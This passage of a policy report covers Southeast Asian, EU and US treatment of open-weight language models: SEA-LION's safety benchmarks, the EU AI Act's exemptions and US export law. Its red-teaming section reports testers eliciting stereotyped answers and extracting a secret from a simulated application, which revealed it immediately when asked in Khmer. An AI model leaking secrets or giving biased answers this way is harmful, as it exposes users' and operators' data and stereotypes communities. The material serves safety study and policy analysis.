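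Knowledge and gaps in knowledge also carry over from the base model. Nemotron 3 Super scored 0 in Burmese on both culture and general knowledge. After adaptation, the larger SEA-LION scored 37.7 on culture and 34.6 on general knowledge, while the smaller one stayed at 0 on culture and reached only 0.7 on general knowledge. Even a successful adaptation adds little text compared with the base model's training data. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as the project added.

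The evidence on refusals is indirect. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared how often SEA-LION models and general models gave safe answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers in Southeast Asian languages, first for prompts translated from English and then for prompts written by local people. The last column averages all the tests, including those in English.

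| Model | Translated prompts | Locally written prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 72.1 | 85.7 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B (Gemma) | 90.1 | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 70.9 | 82.9 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B (Llama) | 94.2 | 80.9 | 91.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2 | 84.7 | 90.2 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B (Gemma) | 94.3 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

SEA-LION version 3 was safer overall than its base models, while version 4 was about as safe as Gemma 3. Adapting a model evidently doesn't have to damage its safety training. But Gemma 3 judged the answers to the locally written prompts, which could favour Gemma 3 and the SEA-LION model built on it. The paper also reports how often each model answered instead of refusing, but the figures are identical for several different models, so they can't show whether SEA-LION refuses too much.

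For version 4.8, SEA-HELM tests whether a model can recognise unsafe text, which is a different skill from refusing unsafe requests. The larger model improved from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil and from 21.4 to 34.7 in Malay. It fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian and from 45.2 to 41.9 in Filipino, losses that a single average safety score would not show.

Researchers have measured political slant in Qwen and other Chinese models, as a later section describes, but it has not been shown in SEA-LION. Neither SEA-HELM nor SEA-SafeguardBench tests SEA-LION for it. Avoiding a Chinese base model would not remove every route for such influence. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 generated 5 million of the 7.3 million examples in the second round of instruction training for version 3, so the SEA-LION models built on Llama and Gemma were learning from Qwen's answers before AI Singapore adopted Qwen as a base.

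The base model's licence terms also carry over to the models built on it, as they did for BgGPT. Ng and colleagues say version 3 was released under the MIT licence, but Meta's and Google's conditions still apply to it. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence has no such conditions, though an American clause on derivatives of Chinese models, covered in a later section, can make a Qwen base a legal problem for some buyers.

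### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore for red teaming, which means deliberately looking for harmful behaviour in a system. Most specialised in language, society or culture rather than AI. They tested SEA-LION v3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 8B from the Canadian company Cohere. Each country's team tested three of the four models without knowing which was which.

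IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains that participants had to write like ordinary users, without hacking or obvious provocation. They flagged answers they considered biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected each one.

| Test | Answers flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

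The regional languages were Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. In one example from Singapore, a participant asked a model for a dialogue between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, matching local stereotypes. Questions that asked for flattering judgments, such as which Korean region has the prettiest people, were also effective at eliciting biased answers.

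These percentages count only answers that a participant had already flagged, so they don't measure how often the models show bias in everyday use. Part of the gap between English and the other languages could come from stricter grading in English, because IMDA staff graded the English answers while an annotator from each country graded the rest. IMDA warns that participants' language skills and the choice of prompts may also have affected the results. The totals combine four very different models, so they don't show how SEA-LION compares with the others.

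An online round in December 2024 added Tamil and drew 308 participants from seven countries. Annotators accepted 1,887 of its 3,104 flagged answers, or 61 percent.

The second challenge, in 2026, had over 80 participants from 14 countries and tested whether simulated AI applications would leak secret data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English. In Khmer, the same application revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. This single case doesn't show how often Khmer speakers could do the same.

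### Translated and locally written safety tests

SEA-SafeguardBench was designed to separate the effect of language from that of local culture. It covers English and seven regional languages, with 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in three parts:

- The general part takes 600 prompt-and-response pairs from three English benchmarks. Google's translation system produced first drafts, which native speakers then had to edit.
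- For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers wrote matching safe and harmful prompts about 1,338 local topics, in both English and their own language.
- The content-generation part starts from lists of things people should not do in each country. The team turned these into English prompts using templates, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had both translated.

Only the second part consists of prompts that people wrote in their own languages. The third has local subjects but English wording.

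In their main experiment, Tasawong and colleagues tested safeguard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or harmful so that developers can block the harmful text. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of test items that are harmful.

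Classifiers scored lower on prompts in regional languages than on prompts in English, by 5.7 points on the translated part, 6.1 on the locally written part and 5.4 on the content-generation part. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Most classifiers scored higher on the locally written prompts than on the translated ones, so local references alone were not much of an obstacle.

Scores on the content-generation part were about 36 points lower than on the general part, both in English and in regional languages. The authors attribute this to a poor grasp of local norms. But about 58 percent of the general prompts are harmful, compared with 22 percent of the content-generation prompts, so random guessing would also score about 36 points lower. The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the cultural questions are.

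The labels are also a problem. Over half of the content-generation prompts are labelled "sensitive", often because annotators could not agree, and the scoring treats these as safe. Some prompts are labelled harmful more because they offend local pride or custom than because they threaten anyone's safety, such as one asking for text that mocks a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting. As with the Arabic and Korean benchmarks, a model can score badly for allowing speech that people elsewhere would consider harmless.

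When told to consider the country's norms, SEA-LION v4 scored 7.3 points higher as a classifier of regional-language content-generation prompts, while GPT-4o scored 1.5 points lower and Llama 3.3 scored 2.7 points lower. The paper attributes the gain to SEA-LION's regional training, but it did not run the same test on Gemma 3, the Google model SEA-LION v4 is based on, so the gain could have come from Google's training instead.

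*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compares translated and local prompts more directly, by pairing each direct translation with a version adapted to local circumstances, in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer. Across four small open models, the adapted prompts had a higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. A developer that tests only with translations would therefore probably underestimate how often its model gives harmful answers.

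Machine translation without human checks adds its own errors. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which introduces safeguard models for the region, notes that another benchmark it uses, SEALS, was made this way. *IndoSafety*, by Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), provides a human-verified alternative for Indonesian and Indonesia's local languages. Version 3 of SEA-LION supports Khmer and Lao, but SEA-HELM covers neither, and Tasawong and colleagues could not find qualified annotators for them.

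### Voluntary guidance and Vietnam's law

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common AI law that could require such tests. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024, recommends practices such as risk assessment and human oversight, and a 2025 supplement covers generative AI. Both are voluntary, but member states can apply their own laws on matters such as data protection.

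Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and sets duties according to a system's risk. A company that builds a product on SEA-LION may therefore face binding AI rules in Vietnam but only ASEAN's voluntary guidance in a neighbouring country. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore wants to bring the region's approaches closer together when it chairs ASEAN.

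## The European Union: how the AI Act treats released weights

Unlike ASEAN's voluntary guide, the EU's AI Act binds any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even one that is based elsewhere and charges nothing. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. The developer, not the site that hosts the files, is then the model's provider. A free and open-source licence exempts the provider from some duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

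The Act leaves several of these terms vague. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the guidelines give the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, six operations per parameter per training token.

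For EuroLLM-9B, the model that Amália's developers adapted, and its roughly 4 trillion training tokens, that gives:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about twice the threshold, which most of the national models trained from scratch also exceed. The Commission counts a developer's later training as part of the same model, so the Apertus figures include the tokens added for version 1.5.

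| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B (2023) | 3.1 × 10²² | No | No |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.2 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Jais 2 70B | 9 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 9.1 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| ALIA-40b | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |

The threshold is only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. A model below the threshold can count as general-purpose in exceptional cases if it handles a wide range of tasks well, and one could argue that the first Jais does.

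Publicly funded developers might argue that the Act doesn't cover them, because a developer places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines don't settle whether this includes a university that gives a model away. But according to a footnote, the Commission changed its proposed threshold because academic and non-profit groups had trained some of its reference models purely for research, and it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The argument looks weak for Apertus and Amália, because their developers intend them for products and public services. If a consortium releases a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

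### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It can require users to credit the developer or to release modified versions on similar terms. It can also ban uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, requires large users to obtain an extra licence, or requires separate commercial agreements.

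The table applies these criteria to licences from the earlier sections. The results are interpretations, not Commission rulings.

| Licence | Example | Qualifies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Apertus, ALIA-40b | Yes | Users mainly have to keep notices and credit the developer |
| Falcon licence | Later Falcon models | Unclear | Depends on how far its list of banned uses goes |
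| Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | Probably not | Google can restrict use |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Llama 3.1 | No | Companies with very large user numbers need a separate licence |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | No | Larger companies that sell access need a separate agreement |
| First K-EXAONE licence | K-EXAONE | No | Commercial distribution needs a separate agreement |
| Non-commercial | Tiny Aya | No | Bans commercial use |

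The developer also must not make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free weights, but it cannot require users to buy support to get the model. Requiring personal data in exchange for a download also counts as making money from access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A download form that collects email addresses for marketing could disqualify a model from the exemption.

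*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, suggests that developers of commercial models add terms making anyone who modifies the model responsible for the result. It warns that such terms could put an open-source model's exemption at risk.

### Which duties fall away and which remain

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the Act's text as amended up to July 2026, lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 54 adds a fifth, for providers outside the EU.

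| Duty | With a qualifying open release |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Falls away |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their products | Falls away |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU, if based outside it | Falls away |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Remains |

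A provider that uses the exemption still has to publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. A good model card would probably contain most of this.

The two remaining duties both concern training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, they were kept because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect the opt-outs that EU law lets copyright owners use to keep their works out of text and data mining. The Apertus team's retroactive use of robots.txt files is one such method. The training-data summary may be the only public account of the data when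 a developer releases only the weights, but it adds little to what outsiders can learn from Apertus's published data scripts.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a month before the release of Apertus. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain an old model if retraining is impossible or the necessary information is missing, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

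The exemption covers the model but not every product built with it. The Act has a separate exception for open-source AI systems, which Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls "surprisingly limited" because it does not cover prohibited or high-risk systems. A company that uses Apertus to screen job applicants, for example, cannot rely on the model's licence to avoid the rules for high-risk systems.

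### When the Act presumes systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. The open-source exemption does not cover such a model, so its provider must meet all the ordinary duties. The provider must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

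The training compute of Apertus 1.5 70B is 71 percent of the threshold, and would reach it after about 7 trillion more tokens. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, but Apertus would still be just below the threshold if its compute were 30 percent higher than estimated.

A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can use evidence such as benchmark scores to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Apertus's developers could make that argument fairly easily for a future version. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless, because it regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties.

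For this threshold, the Commission counts the compute used for the training run, for generating synthetic training data (unless that data is public), and for training any weights the provider merges into the model or starts from. But providers can leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which theirs was distilled. A small model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability through distillation while its counted compute stays low.

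Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are harder to classify. They have 2.8 trillion and 1 trillion total parameters, respectively. If Kimi K3 were dense, it would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after only 600 billion training tokens. If it activates only some of its parameters for each token, as the Korean models do, only those should count. The table shows how many tokens such a model needs to reach the threshold.

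| Active parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 25B | 67T |
| 50B | 33T |
| 100B | 17T |
| 200B | 8T |

The missing inputs are the number of parameters each model activates per token and the number of tokens it was trained on. The largest Korean models activate about 5 percent of their parameters. At 5 percent, Kimi K3 would use 140 billion parameters per token and cross the threshold at 12 trillion training tokens, fewer than the first Apertus was trained on. At 2 percent, it would cross at 30 trillion, still fewer than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the threshold. Mistral Large 4 would use 50 billion parameters per token at 5 percent and cross at 33 trillion tokens, so it could be above or below the threshold.

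Chip-hours could answer the question without either figure. The guidelines let providers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, as in one of the guidelines' examples, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours.

Moonshot AI must provide the full documentation for Kimi K3 regardless of the model's training compute, because its licence doesn't qualify for the exemption. Whether Mistral Large 4 is exempt depends on both its training compute and its licence.

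The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the threshold, some large open models could regain the exemption.

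### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

Most national projects adapt an existing model, and few of them become providers. The Commission's test is whether the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the adaptation used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Adding 100 billion tokens to EuroLLM-9B takes

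6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) = 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

or 2.5 percent of the original compute. If the model stays the same size, the parameters cancel out and only the token counts matter:

| Adapted model | Tokens added | Tokens in the base model's training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amália | 107B | 4T | 2.7% |
| Latam-GPT | 300B | About 15T | 2% |
| SEA-LION v4 (Qwen) | 100B | 36T | 0.3% |

A team adapting EuroLLM-9B would have to train it on about 1.33 trillion new tokens to become a provider under the AI Act. All the Arabic text used for Jais 2 is less than half that amount, and SK Telecom's entire crawl of the Korean web, at 1.37 trillion tokens, would only just be enough. Few languages have that much text, so the test will almost never apply to a team that adapts a model to a smaller language. The Commission acknowledges that few current modifications meet the test, which it calls "primarily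 forward-looking".

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. Latam-GPT's additional training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times the lower threshold, so its developers would count as providers, with the duties that entails, if Meta had not disclosed roughly how much text it used to train Llama 3.1.

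A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that these duties apply straight away to significant changes made since 2 August 2025, even if the original model is older and its provider has until 2027 to comply. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

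The rule saves small teams a lot of work, but it also leaves some training data outside the Act's summary requirement. Amália's team added 5.8 billion tokens from the Portuguese web archive, and the Act does not require a public summary of them because the team is not a provider under the one-third test. Copyright law still applies.

Compute is also a poor measure of changes to safety, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, but the guidelines give no example of this.

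### When the developer excludes the EU

Some developers would rather keep their models out of the EU than comply with the Act. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU, and a German company builds it into a product that it sells in Germany. The original developer is normally the model's provider, even if it never dealt with anyone in the EU. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the German company becomes the provider instead. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models contain such an exclusion.

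The German company probably could not claim the exemption, because a licence that bans use in the EU is not free and open-source. It would then have to document how another developer trained the model, and it would also be breaching the licence. The guidelines do not specify whether a clause in the licence is enough to exclude the EU if people there can still download the files.

### What the Commission can do about copies

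The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to supply information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a small public project, the maximum would be €15 million, nearly three times the initial funding for Amália, though any actual fine would depend on the case.

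*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can include everything the provider's own employees can access, and more. Evaluators can download an open-weight model's weights themselves, but they may still need the provider's help to examine unpublished material.

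According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, defines a recall for AI systems as getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The publisher of open weights can't do any of these to copies that people already have. Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over someone who merely has a copy.

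The Commission would therefore need to act before a release or very soon after it. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including a block on making a model available, if there is a risk of serious damage and it has made a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules. Providers must notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it should have advance warning of those, but it may learn of smaller ones only when they appear online.

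The EU AI Office's resources are limited too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these are not enough.

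Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the first test of these powers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies keep their leading models on their own servers, so the test is unlikely to show how the Commission would handle a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The Code of Practice and tests in other languages

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show compliance with the Act. For providers that follow it, the Commission focuses on checking whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce fines in light of those commitments. Other providers must show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

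The Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was among them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. National projects build on Meta's Llama more than on any other model family, so Meta's refusal affects more of them than another company's would.

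The Act does not require providers to test safety in EU languages other than English. For models below 10²⁵ FLOP, it does not require safety testing in any language, although providers of closed models must document whatever testing they did. Providers of models above the threshold must evaluate them using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, but the European Commission does not mention languages in its summary of this duty or in its descriptions of the Code in the guidelines and the FAQ. A requirement to test in Polish or Greek, for example, would have to come from the Code's detailed measures or from the Commission's own requests.

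The Commission could argue that a provider that tested only in English has not properly assessed risks across the EU, which has 24 official languages. It could also run its own tests in other languages. Amália's developers tested in European Portuguese by choice. The Act did not require the Apertus team, whose main safety tests were in English, to do more.

### A loophole or too narrow

Critics say that the exemption defines open source too loosely and that it exempts developers from too little. inno3's *Open source and AI* makes both criticisms. It objects that the Act's definition of open source guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model, which allows companies to practise "open washing", calling a model open while restricting what people do with it. It also considers the exemption largely a formality, because the copyright policy and the training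 summary remain compulsory.

The guidelines address much of the complaint about restrictive licences, since Llama's licence would not qualify for the exemption, but they still let developers claim it without releasing their training data. Alibaba, which published Qwen3.5's weights but not its training data, is eligible for the same exemption as the Apertus team, provided both models are below 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to publish more than weights and basic information.

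Supporters of open source generally welcome the exemption but find it limited. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns developers that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". The copyright duty is probably easier to meet than it sounds, at least for a well-funded team. Apertus lost only a small share of its text by respecting opt-outs, with little apparent effect on quality. The duty would be harder for a small team that relies on a few national publishers or archives, because each opt-out could remove a much larger share of its text.

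The case for a broader exemption is weakest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A fully open model's documentation may already be public, which would make some of the paperwork redundant. But publishing data and code does not make a capable model less dangerous, and its developer cannot withdraw the weights once others have downloaded them.

The exemption matters less for safety than either side suggests, because it mainly removes paperwork. A company that keeps a 9-billion-parameter model on its own servers must write more documentation than the developers of EuroLLM, but neither has to test whether its model refuses dangerous requests unless the Commission designates that model as a systemic risk.

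## The United States: export law for published weights and limits on buying Chinese models

US rules on open-weight models mostly concern where the weights come from and where they are sent, whereas in the EU the main duties fall on the developer that places a model on the market. US export law can require a licence from anyone who sends technology abroad, and procurement law bars the Defense Department and its contractors from using certain Chinese models. Export law mostly does not apply to published weights, so the US government has recently focused on government purchasing and on the chips that Chinese developers use for training.

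### Why published weights fall outside export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Under the EAR, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit this law better than any other part of an AI model, because they are the technology itself.

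Section 734.7 of the EAR (15 CFR 734.7) excludes published information from these controls. Software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. A user in Sofia or Shanghai can therefore download a Gemma model from Google's public download page without an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion to the free access to information that the First Amendment protects.

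Models under MIT or Apache 2.0 clearly meet the test, but some other releases that people call open may not. Conditions such as Llama's naming rule probably don't disqualify a model, because anyone can still pass it on. But in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and a release like that would probably not count as published. The exclusion also covers only public weights, so if an American company fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR, though the company may not need a licence to export them.

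Other countries' laws contain the same exclusion. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement on export controls among more than forty states, including the United States, South Korea, Switzerland and most EU members, but not China. Its general notes exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which they define much as US law does, and copyrighted material can qualify. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation repeats this definition. Under these rules, the developers of Apertus, Amália and the Korean models can publish their weights worldwide without an export licence.

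### The AI Diffusion Rule

Only one American rule has put model weights on the export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and exempted open-weight models. A company could therefore publish a model's weights without a licence, even if it might have needed one to copy the unpublished weights to a data centre abroad.

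The threshold was too high to affect any of the national models. Training Apertus 1.5 70B took about a fourteenth of the threshold amount of compute. Even Kimi K3 would need about 119 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, assuming it uses 5 percent of its parameters for each token. That is more than three times as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3.

The control had no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The entry for weights, 4E091, stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it as part of a new rule on chips, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

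### Exporting weights and giving access

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The order came in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires a single company to get a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

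The legal basis was doubtful because Anthropic's customers never received the weights and only sent prompts and got answers back. The table compares this kind of access with other ways a foreign user can benefit from an American model.

| What happens | What the foreign user receives | Is it an export under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads published weights | The whole model | No, because published information is outside the EAR |
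| Receives unpublished weights, for example as an employee | The whole model | Probably yes |
| Sends prompts to a hosted model | Answers | Disputed |
| Gets an answer with information needed to build a controlled item | That information | Arguably yes, for that answer |

The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. The EAR cover them only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that giving someone a model's answer releases the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it.

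The comparison with object code still counts against the government even if it replies that access allows distillation, because distillation also takes a lot of work. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein attributes the bill to the fact that export controls have not traditionally covered online software services.

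An open-weight release, by contrast, is the clearest kind of transfer, since the user receives the entire model, but export law does not apply because the model is public. An order like the one in June would achieve very little against a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The release itself is the last chokepoint before publication.

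### A licence before publication

Model weights are subject to the EAR until their developer publishes them. Developers normally need no licence to do so, because weights are no longer on the control list and most unlisted items can be exported to most countries without one. BIS could try to change this by listing certain weights again and treating the upload as an export. It has narrowed the exclusion for published material before. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do files posted online that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer.

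BIS could also send an "is informed" letter to a developer just before a launch. The June letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. BIS could argue that a public download page serves those users too, although that reasoning would apply to almost anything on the internet.

A licensing rule would face a serious First Amendment challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The government imposed a similar rule in the 1990s, when it required a licence to post encryption source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v.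 Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Weights differ from source code in ways that help the government's case. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a training program sets the weights, and nobody can read an argument in them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government regulate what the code does. A licence requirement based on a model's measured ability to carry out cyberattacks would fit that reasoning fairly well, but one based on the model's political answers would not.

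Developers could answer that weights carry deliberate expression. The Apertus team trained its model to follow a charter of Swiss values, and the Jais 2 team trained its model to discuss regional politics in a particular way. Researchers also publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them. These arguments are reasonable, but they probably would not protect a model's ability to write working attack code.

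In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, and to stop a film, it had to go to court and prove its case. A licence requirement with similar limits, covering only a few models with dangerous capabilities shown in testing, might well survive a First Amendment challenge, but the June directive had none of these features.

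### Which restrictions on Chinese models are in force

Americans can freely download published Chinese weights, and many companies do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated this use for seven months, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that models would be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt and rename them.

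The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Defense Department and its contractors | In force |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Defense Department | Proposed |
| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October |
| New Entity List designations over distillation | Exporters dealing with the listed developers | None as of mid-October |
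| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion in November |
| Remote access rule | Suppliers and data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Defense Department must remove AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical functions.

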